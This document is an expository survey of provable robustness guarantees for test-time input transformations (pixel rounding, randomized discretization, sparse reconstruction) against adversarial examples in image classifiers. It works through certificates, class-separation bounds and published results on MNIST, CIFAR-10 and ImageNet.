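# Provable guarantees for test-time transformation defences

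## What a proof about a test-time transformation has to show

A test-time transformation defence changes every input just before classification to try to undo any attack on it. The change can range from JPEG compression to rebuilding the whole image with a generative model, which is called purification. Designers have usually justified these defences with experiments that attack the system and measure how often it still answers correctly. A smaller body of work offers theorems instead. Each theorem starts from assumptions about the data, the attack, the classifier or the true labels, and concludes that the classifier will label the transformed input correctly for any attack within some limit.

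The attacks in question produce adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly and on purpose so that a model misclassifies them. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, give the example of a stop sign that a vision system takes for a speed-limit sign after a small perturbation. The limit on the attacker is the perturbation budget, written ε, and it means little until one says how to measure a change. Three measures are common:

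- ℓ0 counts the input values that the attacker changed, however large each change (strictly it is not a norm, but the name has stuck).
- ℓ2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value.

If an attacker changes a three-pixel image by (0.03, 0, −0.04), the size of the change is 2 in ℓ0, 0.05 in ℓ2 and 0.04 in ℓ∞. The choice of measure matters more in larger images. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a common ℓ∞ limit for small colour photographs is 8/255, or about 0.031. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 colour pictures, has 3,072 values, and changing them all by 8/255 makes an ℓ2 change of about 1.7. A guarantee against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5 would not cover this attack.

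Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, use a formulation that fits nearly every defence of this kind. A transformation T acts on the input, and a base classifier F labels the result, so the defended classifier is F(T(x)). Given a clean input x, the attacker looks for some z within ε of x for which F(T(z)) is wrong. A black-box attacker sees only outputs, a grey-box attacker knows F but not T, and a white-box attacker knows both. If T involves random choices, the white-box attacker knows their distribution but not the particular draw.

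### Why experiments did not settle the question

Most white-box testing uses gradients. The attacker computes how a small change in each input value would affect the classifier's loss, moves the input a step in the direction that raises the loss, trims it back into the budget and repeats, sometimes thousands of times. When a transformation T is applied before the classifier, the attacker has to compute the gradient through T as well. If T rounds pixel values, its derivative is zero almost everywhere and the attack stalls. If T is random, a gradient computed for one draw may be a poor guide to the next. If an attack fails for these reasons, misclassified inputs may still exist within the budget, and a better search may find them.

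Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) carried out that better search in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that had been presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without proof, and found that seven relied on a hidden or useless gradient. Using simple methods, they broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. For a T without a usable derivative, they ran the defended classifier unchanged but computed the gradient as though T were the identity function, which works because T(x) is close to x in most such defences. For a random T, they averaged the gradient over many draws. These attacks are adaptive, meaning that the attacker designs them against the whole defended classifier after the defender has fixed every detail.

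| Transformation | Data and budget | Accuracy under the designers' own attack | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (each pixel becomes a string of ones and zeros) | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (purification) | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| Strongest of five image transformations, including JPEG compression and patch replacement | ImageNet, normalised ℓ2 0.01 | over 60% | 0% |

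The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces an image of a digit with the nearest one that a generative network can produce. Defense-GAN kept 55% accuracy, in part because its search for the nearest output was inexact. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial images among the network's own outputs, and an exact search would have left those images unchanged.

A single successful attack refutes a defence, so a defender has to rule out every attack, including those nobody has thought of yet. Athalye and colleagues listed warning signs of a hidden gradient, such as a one-step attack that beats an iterative one, or an attack with an unlimited budget that still fails. Other researchers then began treating a clean result on this checklist as sufficient. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argued that this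 is not enough, because the signs do not cover every way a gradient can mislead. This record shows why a proof is attractive, and Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, cite the broken transformations when they introduce their own provable one.

### Certificates, theorems and measured accuracy

Chen and colleagues formulate the property to prove as F(T(z)) = y for every z within ε of x, where y is the true label of x. This condition doesn't depend on how the attacker finds z, so a proof of it covers white-box and adaptive attacks. The condition assumes that the attacked input keeps the label of the clean one, which is reasonable for faint noise on a photograph but less so for large ε.

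A certificate is a condition that can be checked for a single input and implies this property. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the defended classifier labels correctly and that also have a certificate. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under the attacks that were tried. Suppose the defended classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly without an attack, 620 of these have a certificate, and the best known attack succeeds on 150 of the 900. Certified accuracy is then 62%, empirical robust accuracy is 75%, and accuracy under the worst possible attack lies between the two. The gap consists of 130 images with neither a certificate nor a known successful attack. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes that computing a network's robust accuracy is NP-hard, so closing this gap exactly is generally infeasible for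 large networks.

A theorem about a data distribution covers inputs that nobody has collected yet. If the distribution satisfies some condition, the defended classifier is right on every attacked input, or on all but a small fraction. The condition is the weak point, because nobody can inspect the whole distribution of natural images. A certificate requires no assumptions about the data, but it has to be obtained separately for each input, and most inputs may not have one. Extending certificates to a claim about future inputs requires ordinary statistics, with the test set treated as a random sample.

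Proofs also differ in whether they establish that a prediction is correct or only that it is stable. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a classifier robust at x if it gives the same answer throughout the ball of radius ε around x, and astute if that answer is also the true label. A classifier that always answers "cat" is robust everywhere, but on ten equally common classes it is right only a tenth of the time. Salman and colleagues guarantee stability, meaning that the prediction stays fixed within a computed radius. No proof can guarantee more for an input that arrives without a label. Stability is still useful for such an input. If the attack moved the clean input by at most ε, and the received input z has a certified radius of at least ε, then the clean input lies within that radius and would have received the same prediction, so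 the attack did not change the prediction. Accuracy on labelled test data measures how often the classifier's predictions are correct.

### The two-step pattern

Most proofs about a deterministic transformation have the same skeleton. For a clean input x with label y, one names a set S(x) and shows two things:

- (a) for every z within ε of x, the transformed input T(z) lies in S(x);
- (b) F gives the label y to every member of S(x).

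It follows that F(T(z)) = y for every allowed attack. Suppose an input is a pair of numbers, the attacker can change only the second, and T replaces the second with 0. The clean input (3, 7) and the attacked input (3, 52) both become (3, 0), so S(x) contains a single point and step (a) holds however large the change. Step (b) then requires only that F be right at (3, 0), which we can check by running F once. But if the second number carried the information about the class, inputs of both classes can become (3, 0), and F cannot be right for both.

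The two steps are in tension. A transformation that turns every image into the same grey square makes (a) trivial and (b) hopeless. If the transformation leaves the image alone, S(x) is the whole ball of radius ε, and (b) is the original problem of making F robust. Useful transformations lie between these extremes, and how to prove (b) depends on the form of S(x). If S(x) is a short list of points, F can be run on each of them. If it is a smaller ball, say of radius 0.1 where the attacker had 0.5, then T has reduced the attack without removing it, and the proof still needs a base classifier that is robust at 0.1. Many theorems prove (a) but only assume (b), and that assumption can contain much of the difficulty.

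A proof can fail even when no attack exists, because S(x) may contain points that no allowed z reaches, and F may be wrong only on those points.

When T is random, the proof compares distributions rather than single transformed inputs. The usual starting measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose the distributions of T(x) and T(z) are within τ of each other for every allowed z. Then the probability that F gives the label y is at most τ lower under attack than on the clean input, because F giving that label is one such event. If F is right on 90% of the random draws for x and τ is 0.3, it is right on at least 60% of the draws for z, and a majority vote over many draws comes out right.

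Suppose T adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel, and x and z lie at ℓ2 distance ε. Then τ = 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. When ε = σ/2, τ is about 0.20, so any class that wins more than 70% of the draws on the clean image keeps its majority under attack. This argument does not depend on F's internal structure. In practice one estimates the class's share of the draws by sampling, so the certificate holds only with a stated statistical confidence.

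### Class separation

Both patterns assume that a correct answer exists. Whether one exists depends on the class separation, which is the smallest distance between clean inputs of different classes.

Suppose that x belongs to class A, x′ belongs to class B, and the distance between them is at most 2ε. Their midpoint m = (x + x′)/2 then lies within ε of each, so an attacker can turn either of them into m. (For ℓ0, averaging does not work, but the attacker can build m by copying half of the differing values from x and half from x′.) The defended classifier receives m in both cases and returns one label, which is wrong for x or x′. The argument applies to every T, because T followed by F is a function from inputs to labels. If the defence is randomised, the probabilities of answering A and answering B at m add up to at most 1, so it cannot be right more than half the time on both.

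Each such pair forces at least one error, so counting the pairs gives a bound on accuracy. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) does this for two classes. The method is to list which images of one class lie within 2ε of which images of the other, then match as many as possible into pairs that share no image. If 100 images of each class yield 30 such pairs, every classifier makes at least 30 errors in 200 under the best attack, an error rate of at least 15%. For finite data the bound is exact, meaning that some classifier achieves it. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gives a shorter proof of the same characterisation.

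The count also works for classes that overlap. Let two equally common classes follow bell curves with means −1 and 1 and standard deviation 0.5. Both curves are positive everywhere, so the class separation is zero, but the best classifier errs on only 2.3% of clean inputs. By the formula of Bhagoji and colleagues, an attacker with ε = 0.5 raises the lowest error any defence can achieve to 15.9%. A defence can therefore still be useful when the separation is zero, though it cannot be perfect.

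With three or more classes, the best possible loss can depend on more than which pairs of examples share a reachable point. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) records which groups of examples share one and finds the best possible loss by linear programming. If three examples from three classes overlap only two at a time, a randomised classifier can be right half the time on each. If a single point is reachable from all three, the best average accuracy falls to a third. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) covers other loss functions, including cross-entropy, which most training uses.

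Now suppose instead that all classes lie more than 2ε apart. Let x belong to class A and let z be within ε of x. The distance from z to the set of class A inputs is at most ε. Any input w of another class is more than 2ε from x, and so, by the triangle inequality, more than 2ε − ε = ε from z. The nearest class set is therefore A, and the rule "choose the nearest class set" is right on every attacked input. Yang and colleagues prove a version of this in which classes are at least 2r apart, and they show in addition that one can obtain the classifier from a function that changes slowly around the data. (At a distance of exactly 2r the midpoint is a tie, which the strict inequality avoids.)

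### Measured separations

Yang and colleagues measured these distances in ℓ∞ for four image collections, using an exact search for the nearest differently labelled image. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, repeated the measurements and added CIFAR-100 and STL10. The last column gives half the smaller distance, and ε must be below this value for the nearest-class argument to apply to these images.

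| Dataset | Budget used by Yang and colleagues | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Half the smaller distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.11 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |
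| CIFAR-100 | not measured | 0.067 | 0.114 | 0.034 |
| STL10 | not measured | 0.369 | 0.345 | 0.17 |

The measured separations are large enough for every budget in the table, and for the larger budget of 0.3 that Chen and colleagues use on MNIST. The margin is narrowest on CIFAR-100, where a budget of 8/255 requires a separation above 0.063 and the smallest measured distance is 0.067. The figures also depend on how the data are prepared. Park and colleagues report 0.235 for Restricted ImageNet, while Yang and colleagues report 0.180, and Xiong and colleagues note that the field has no standard way to measure separation.

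Yang and colleagues reached the SVHN figure after removing three of the 73,257 training images. One picture appeared twice, labelled once as a one and once as a five, and another was very noisy. From Restricted ImageNet they removed three duplicated pictures, labelled cat in one copy and dog in the other, and two noisy images. With the duplicates left in, both datasets have zero separation and the theorem does not apply to them, although the duplicates cause only a handful of errors.

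ℓ2 gives a less comfortable picture at large budgets. Bhagoji and colleagues compared images of classes 3 and 7 in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with 2,000 training images per class, and found that the unavoidable error rises above zero as the budget grows. In ℓ∞ the same classes were so far apart that the bound said little. Pydi and Jog likewise obtained non-zero values on real datasets, but Yang and colleagues, citing both works, point out that the bound is zero at the budgets people typically use.

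A finite sample can refute separation but cannot prove it, because adding images can only lower the smallest distance between differently labelled images. It can still show that close pairs are rare. None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images lies within 2ε of a differently labelled training image. If the test images are a random sample, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 3 in 10,000 new images would do so. This bound covers only distances to the 50,000 training images, and two images in neither set may lie closer together.

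The same shortage of data makes it impossible to apply the rule "choose the nearest class set", which requires the set of all possible cats and the set of all possible dogs. The obvious substitute is to choose the class of the nearest training image. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) proves a guarantee for this rule up to half the smallest distance between training points of different classes, but only around the training points themselves. A new cat may lie 0.30 from the nearest cat in the training set and 0.25 from the nearest dog, and so be classified as a dog, even though every dog is far from every cat relative to the budget. Nearest-neighbour theorems on data manifolds deal with this by adding conditions on how densely the sample covers each class.

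Park and colleagues show that the substitute, the nearest-training-image rule, does badly in ℓ∞, with figures from 21.08% on MNIST to 81.77% on CIFAR-10 and 95.47% on CIFAR-100. The column is headed "test accuracy", but these are almost certainly error rates, because they describe the error rate as considerably high. They conclude, against Yang and colleagues, that a conflict between robustness and accuracy is built into the pixel space. This goes further than their evidence, because the experiment shows that one simple rule fails on a limited sample, while the theorem of Yang and colleagues is about whether any suitable rule exists.

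Trained networks fall between the two. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, the best network that Yang and colleagues trained on the training images alone kept 52.32% accuracy under a ten-step gradient attack. A network of the same design, trained with access to the test images, reached 99.99% under attack. Both figures are empirical, so they are only upper bounds on robust accuracy. Still, they suggest that a standard network can represent a nearly perfect robust classifier for those images, and that the difficulty is finding one from the training data.

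## Rounding pixels to a small set of values

Pixel discretization is one of the simplest test-time transformations. The defender chooses a codebook, a short list of allowed pixel values called codewords. T replaces each pixel with the nearest codeword, and the base classifier F labels the result. Using fewer bits per colour is a discretization with evenly spaced codewords. Thermometer encoding, one of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke, also rounds each pixel to one of a few levels before re-encoding it.

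When the clean pixels already lie on codewords, rounding to an evenly spaced grid completely removes any ℓ∞ change smaller than half a step, as Kim, Knitter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantum Parity Representations*. Suppose the codewords are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and a clean pixel is 0.3. An attacker with ε = 0.04 can move it to anything between 0.26 and 0.34, all of which round back to 0.3. T restores the clean image, so F only has to be right on clean images. But pixels in photographs rarely lie on a coarse grid. A pixel of 0.349 rounds to 0.3, but adding 0.002 makes it round to 0.4. Proofs about discretization differ mainly in how they handle these borderline pixels.

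### Choosing the codewords

Chen and colleagues want codewords that are far apart, so that a small change rarely moves a pixel from one codeword to another. The codewords must also represent the images well enough for some classifier to label them. Their algorithm takes the most frequent pixel value in the training images as the first codeword. It then discards every pixel within a distance r of that codeword, takes the most frequent remaining value as the next, and repeats until it has k codewords. Standard clustering methods such as k-means worked less well. On MNIST, with r = 0.6 and k = 2, the codewords are 0 and 1, so T turns every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black. This lowers an ordinary network's accuracy on clean images only slightly, from 99.17% to 98.81%.

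Codewords chosen without regard to the data can destroy the information that F needs. Suppose every image is a single pixel, with value 0.6 in class A and 1 in class B. Rounding to the codewords 0 and 1 turns both classes into 1, so no F can distinguish them. Rounding to the codewords 0.6 and 1 keeps the classes distinct under any change below 0.2, half the class separation.

### Checking every image the attacker can reach

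The local certificate of Chen and colleagues limits which codewords each pixel can be rounded to after an attack. Let d be the distance from the clean pixel to its nearest codeword, and D its distance to another codeword. After an attack, the pixel is at most d + ε from the first codeword and at least D − ε from the second, so it can switch to the second only if D is at most d + 2ε. The defender lists the codewords within this limit for each pixel, forms every image that takes one listed codeword at each pixel, and runs F on all of these images. If F gives the true label every time, no attack within the budget can succeed. In the two-step pattern, the list of images is S(x), the triangle inequality proves step (a), and running F proves step (b).

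With codewords 0 and 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, a pixel below 0.2 stays below 0.5 under any attack, and a pixel above 0.8 stays above it. Only the borderline pixels in between can change codeword. In the four-pixel image (0.05, 0.97, 0.35, 0.70), the first two pixels always become 0 and 1, but the attacker can send each of the others to either codeword. The reachable images are (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 1), so running F on these four shows whether any attack within the budget can change its output. In general, m borderline pixels can produce up to 2^m images.

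Chen and colleagues computed this certificate for all 10,000 MNIST test images. The base classifier was a network trained on attacked images (adversarial training) but not on rounded ones. They capped the number of reachable images at between 2^25 and 2^30, depending on ε, and counted any test image that exceeded the cap as uncertified.

| ε (ℓ∞) | Certified | F wrong on some reachable image | Too many images to check |
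|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.1% | 1.9% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 97.43% | 2.14% | 0.43% |
| 0.10 | 96.43% | 2.27% | 1.3% |
| 0.15 | 69.01% | 1.81% | 29.18% |
| 0.20 | 24.96% | 0.66% | 74.38% |
| 0.30 | 4.31% | 0.02% | 95.67% |

The often-quoted 96.43% is thus the certified accuracy at ε = 0.1. This is higher than the 94.18% that Kolter and Wong (2017) had certified at the same ε with a more elaborate method, though Gowal and colleagues (2018) later reached 97.7% by training a network specifically for certification. The result is also unusually tight because, with only two codewords, at 0 and 1, the attacker can produce every image on the list, so any image that fails the check has a real attack. Accuracy under the worst attack on these test images therefore lies between 96.43% and 97.73%.

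At ε = 0.3 the certificate covers 4.31% of the images, while the same defended classifier kept 97.24% accuracy under a 100-step adaptive attack. Nearly all of this gap comes from images for which the computation was not finished. Chen and colleagues found that in the median MNIST image, 47 of the 784 pixels can change their rounded value, which gives 2^47 reachable images. Checking them at a million images per second would take about four and a half years. The 97.24% also depends heavily on the base classifier, an adversarially trained network that kept 92.62% accuracy under attack at the same ε without rounding. Rounding raised an ordinary network's accuracy under attack from 0% to 75.3%.

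The certificate requires only a true label, a limit on the change to each pixel, and few enough borderline pixels to enumerate. Chen and colleagues extend the result to new images with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error. They report that robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 is at least 94.97%, with 99% confidence. They multiply the test figure by a correction factor, whereas the usual form of the inequality subtracts 1.5 percentage points. The difference hardly matters at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 0.3 subtraction gives a bound of 2.8% rather than the 4.24% they report.

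### A theorem for images made of codewords

Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem that avoids enumeration by assuming more about the data. In their idealised model, each image begins as a skeleton whose pixels are all true codewords. These are equally common and lie at least Γ apart. Every pixel then receives random noise of size at most Γ/8. Given enough training pixels, the counting algorithm finds, with high probability, codewords within a small distance ν of the true ones, provided that Γ is more than 16ν. The theorem applies to every ε up to 5ν.

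Let ν = 1, Γ = 24 and ε = 5. The noise is at most 3, so an attacked pixel is within 3 + 5 = 8 of its true codeword and within 9 of the codeword the algorithm found for it. Any other codeword is at least 24 − 8 − 1 = 15 away, so the pixel always rounds to the right one. (With Γ = 16, both distances would be 8, which explains the condition on Γ.) Whatever the attacker does, T returns the skeleton with each true codeword replaced by its approximation, and F has to be right on that one image. The theorem assumes this last step, since its lower bound on robust accuracy is the accuracy of F when small errors in the codewords shift the colours in the least favourable way.

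The theorem places no conditions on how labels arise, but it requires that images have no borderline pixels. MNIST nearly meets this requirement because most of its pixels are black or nearly white, but the median image still has 47 borderline pixels.

### Why CIFAR-10 resists rounding

CIFAR-10 is much further from the idealised model. The table gives results from an earlier version of the same paper, *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Data-Specific Discretization*, for 1,000 test images under a 40-step adaptive attack. Only the ordinary network was retrained on rounded images, in every row except the last.

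| Codewords | Ordinary network, clean | Ordinary network, ε = 2/255 | Adversarially trained network, clean | Adversarially trained network, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.5% | 46.7% | 63.2% | 24.4% |
| 10 | 81.6% | 43.4% | 78.3% | 34.7% |
| 50 | 89.7% | 37.1% | 84.3% | 39.5% |
| 300 | 94.4% | 20.5% | 87.3% | 46.9% |
| No rounding | 96.2% | 3.0% | 87.3% | 45.6% |

Using fewer codewords makes the ordinary network more robust but less accurate, and no setting does well on both, even at a quarter of the usual budget. For the adversarially trained network, the best codebook gains 1.3 percentage points, which is within sampling error for 1,000 images. Chen and colleagues at first presented these results as an improvement, but by the final version they had concluded that discretization is unlikely to help, except on the simplest datasets, if the base classifier is not already robust.

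Their explanation is that the pixels do not form well-separated clusters. The CIFAR-10 training images contain about 4 million distinct colours, spread through the colour space and most dense along the line of greys. The counting algorithm picks its codewords along that line, so they represent vivid colours badly. Many pixels also lie near a boundary between two codewords. With 300 codewords, the median image has about 300^276 reachable versions, a number with 684 digits, which is too many to enumerate. An ordinary network has misclassified inputs close to almost every image, so it will probably be wrong on at least one of these versions. This last claim is plausible but not proven.

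Chen and colleagues illustrate the conflict with one-pixel images whose class alternates along the range from 0 to 1. If the range is split into 100 equal intervals, with even-numbered intervals in one class and odd-numbered intervals in the other, ten evenly spaced codewords each cover about five intervals of each class, so accuracy falls to about half. A hundred codewords, one per interval, restore accuracy, but a change of just over 0.005 can then move any pixel into an interval of the other class. The example is weaker than it looks because the two classes touch. Their class separation is zero, so no defence could do well at that budget. Yang and colleagues measured that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are far apart relative to the budget, so the difficulty of that dataset must have another cause. Rounding treats each pixel separately, and two images can be far apart overall while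 most of their pixels are near the border between two codewords.

Retraining on attacked and rounded images did not solve the problem either. With 50 or 300 codewords, accuracy under attack exceeded 98% on the training images but stayed below 50% on the test images. Chen and colleagues suggest that retraining corrects the labels of the rounded images around each training image, but that attacks on test images lead to different rounded images.

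### A separate codebook for each image

A dataset can lack clear colour clusters even when each image has them. A stop sign, for instance, is mostly red and white. In *Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness*, Feng, Feng and Prakash (2020) therefore build a separate codebook from each input image. They prove that this helps on an artificial version of MNIST. Each digit in it has exactly two grey levels, at least w apart on the scale from 0 to 255, and the pair varies between images.

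Their transformation splits the pixels at the midpoint between the darkest and the brightest. Suppose the clean levels are 100 and 140 and the attacker can change each pixel by up to 9. The dark pixels then lie between 91 and 109 and the bright ones between 131 and 149. The midpoint lies between 111 and 129, so it always separates the two groups. The same argument works whenever the attacker's maximum change ε is below w/4, where w is the gap between the clean levels. Turning the lower group black and the upper group white recovers the original two-tone digit, so robust accuracy equals the clean accuracy of F on such digits.

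With a fixed codebook, some image in this dataset has a grey level at the boundary between two codewords, so a change of 1 can split a uniform area in two. Feng and colleagues conclude that a fixed codebook allows no guarantee without further assumptions, though they do not show that F would misclassify the resulting image. Their proof does not use a fixed codebook, but it requires every clean image to have exactly two grey levels, which photographs do not.

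For photographs, the evidence is only experimental, from adversarially trained networks and a method that adds blurring. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 in ℓ∞, accuracy under attack was 51.72% without rounding, 50.14% with a codebook for each image, and 51.97% with blurring as well. Against ℓ2 attacks, the two steps together raised accuracy from 20.15% to 38.46%. On RESISC45, a set of satellite and aerial photographs, accuracy under ℓ∞ attack rose from 43.89% to 53.33%. The attack approximated the gradient of the rounding step by treating that step as the identity function, and a better attack could lower all of these figures.

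### Adding noise before rounding

Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, deal with borderline pixels by making their codes random. They add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel, then round it to the nearest of k codewords. The codewords come from s randomly sampled pixels of the same image, with separate noise added. The proof allows a different standard deviation for this noise, but the experiments use the same σ. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) later put noise and rounding into one framework, in which the attacker chooses among distributions of transformed inputs. The number of clean training examples sufficient for learning grows only logarithmically with the number of distributions.

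The proof of Zhang and Liang compares the distributions of T(x) and T(z) by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence of P from Q is the average of log(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P. It is zero when the two agree, and it adds up over independent pixels. For an image with n pixels and q colour channels, noise alone gives

KL ≤ nqε²/2σ².

With rounding, the bound becomes

The KL divergence is at most sqε²/2σ² plus the sum, over all pixels, of the largest divergence that an allowed change to a pixel can cause between its two random codewords.

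The first term covers the attacker's influence on the codebook, which depends on only s noisy pixels. It follows from the data processing inequality, because applying the same procedure to two random inputs cannot increase the divergence between them. Once the codebook is fixed, the defence rounds each pixel independently, so the pixels' divergences add up to the second term.

To get from images to labels, Zhang and Liang define the margin as the probability that F gives the true label minus the probability of the likeliest wrong label. An attack can lower the margin by at most twice the total variation distance between the two distributions of labels. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation distance by √(KL/2), so the loss is at most √(2·KL), with the divergence taken between labels. By the data processing inequality again, the labels diverge no more than the transformed images do. The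 true label therefore remains the likeliest if

KL < margin²/2,

and a majority vote over enough draws will find it. (The paper's formal statement prints this condition with the sign reversed.) If F is right on 90% of the draws and gives one wrong label on the rest, the margin is 0.8 and the divergence must stay below 0.32. Since the margin cannot exceed 1, a bound of 0.5 or more certifies nothing.

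Zhang and Liang set σ = 0.15 on MNIST. At ε = 0.1, noise alone gives a bound of 0.22 per pixel and 174 for the whole image, which is useless. If the codewords are fixed at 0 and 1, a black pixel contributes only about 0.0025, because it almost always rounds to 0 with or without the attack. A mid-grey pixel still contributes 0.14. Even for an image with only black and white pixels, the total is 1.9, so Zhang and Liang also shrink the image before rounding. At this budget they shrink it to 7 × 7 pixels, which reduces the total to 0.12.

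The proof drops the assumption of separated clusters and the enumeration of reachable images, and it works for any F. However, it requires a large margin on the clean image and a small total divergence, and in practice the divergence stays small only when pixels are clustered. The computed certificates involve some approximation, because Zhang and Liang estimate the divergences by sampling and check only the extreme changes to each pixel.

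They report that, on shrunken MNIST images, certified accuracy at every budget exceeds the undefended network's accuracy under attack, which is 12.0% at ε = 0.1. This is hard to reconcile with their stated settings of s = 100 and σ = 0.15, which make the codebook term alone about 22 at that budget. A certificate there would require different settings, such as codewords fixed in advance, which make the term zero. Under an adaptive attack that averaged 20 gradients per step, the full-size defence kept 94.4% accuracy at ε = 0.1. Applying it to an adversarially trained MNIST network made the network less robust.

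On 1,000 ImageNet images, with attack budgets measured on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, the undefended network kept 6.0% accuracy at ε = 2. Noise alone raised this to 29.9%, and noise with rounding raised it to 46.0%. At ε = 4 the three figures were 2.3%, 11.4% and 29.4%. The attack used a smooth approximation of the rounding step, and a more direct attack might lower these figures. Rounding cut the divergence bound to about a third of the bound for noise alone, although tighter proof methods exist for noise alone. The bound still adds up over every pixel of a large image, and Zhang and Liang obtained useful certificates only for ε below 0.1, a change too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store.

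## Recovering sparse signals from attacked inputs

Rounding ignores how an image's pixels relate to each other. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, which is why JPEG can store an image in far fewer numbers than it has pixels. Several defences rely on the same regularity. They assume that a clean image is a combination of a few simple patterns and remove whatever part of the input does not fit.

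For images with n pixels, an orthonormal basis is a set of n patterns ψ₁, …, ψₙ, each of ℓ2 length 1 and perpendicular to all the others. Every image can be written as a weighted sum of these patterns in exactly one way. The weight of a pattern, called its coefficient, is the sum of the pixel-by-pixel products of the pattern and the image. An image is K-sparse in the basis if at most K of its coefficients are nonzero.

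In four dimensions the Haar basis, the simplest wavelet basis, consists of

- ψ₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2
- ψ₂ = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2
- ψ₃ = (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2
- ψ₄ = (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2.

The image x = (0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8) has coefficients 1.6, 0, 0 and 0, so it is 1-sparse in this basis, although none of its pixels is zero. Photographs are only approximately sparse, with a few large coefficients and many small ones.

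### Keeping the largest coefficients

In *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) propose a transformation they call a sparsifying front end. It computes all n coefficients of the input, keeps the K largest in absolute value, sets the rest to zero and converts the result back into an image. A clean K-sparse image passes through unchanged. The result for an attacked image x + e depends on whether e changes which K coefficients are largest.

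Suppose the attacker can change each pixel by at most ε. The coefficient of ψᵢ then changes by at most ε times the ℓ1 norm of ψᵢ, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Let M be the largest ℓ1 norm in the basis, and let λ be the smallest of the K non-zero coefficients of x in absolute value. After the attack, each of these K coefficients is still at least λ − εM, and every other coefficient, having been zero, is at most εM. The front end therefore keeps the same K positions whenever

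λ > 2εM.

In the Haar example, M = 2 and λ = 1.6, so the position is safe for any ε below 0.4. If the clean image's discarded coefficients are not all zero, the same argument works with λ replaced by the gap between the smallest kept coefficient and the largest discarded one.

The condition is easier to meet with patterns confined to a few pixels, because these have small ℓ1 norms. The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG uses, includes a constant pattern. On a 28 × 28 MNIST image, this pattern has 784 entries of 1/28, so its ℓ1 norm is 28. With pixels scaled from −1 to 1 and ε = 0.25, λ would have to exceed 14. The squares of all the coefficients add up to at most 784, so no image can have more than three coefficients above 14. If no pattern has an ℓ1 norm above 8, the norm of a pattern with entries of ±1/8 on an 8 × 8 block, the threshold drops to 4 and up to 48 coefficients could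 exceed it. Marzi and colleagues therefore recommend wavelets over the DCT.

### The effect on a linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and chooses the class by the score's sign. Without a defence, the best attack lowers every pixel with a positive weight by ε and raises every pixel with a negative weight by ε. This lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, where w is the vector of weights.

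If the kept positions do not change, the front end turns x + e into x + Pe, where P is the projection onto the K kept patterns. The score then changes by w·Pe. Since P is symmetric, this equals Pw·e, which is at most ε‖Pw‖₁.

For the image x = (0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8), the weights w = (3, −2, 1, 1), ε = 0.35 and K = 1, the clean score is 2.4. Without the front end, an attack can lower it by 0.35 × 7 = 2.45, to −0.05, which changes the predicted class. With the front end, the position condition holds because 1.6 is greater than 2 × 0.35 × 2 = 1.4. T keeps only the pattern ψ₁, so it replaces every pixel with the average of all four, and Pw is (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75). The score can fall by at most 0.35 × 3 = 1.05, to 1.35, so the predicted class stays the same.

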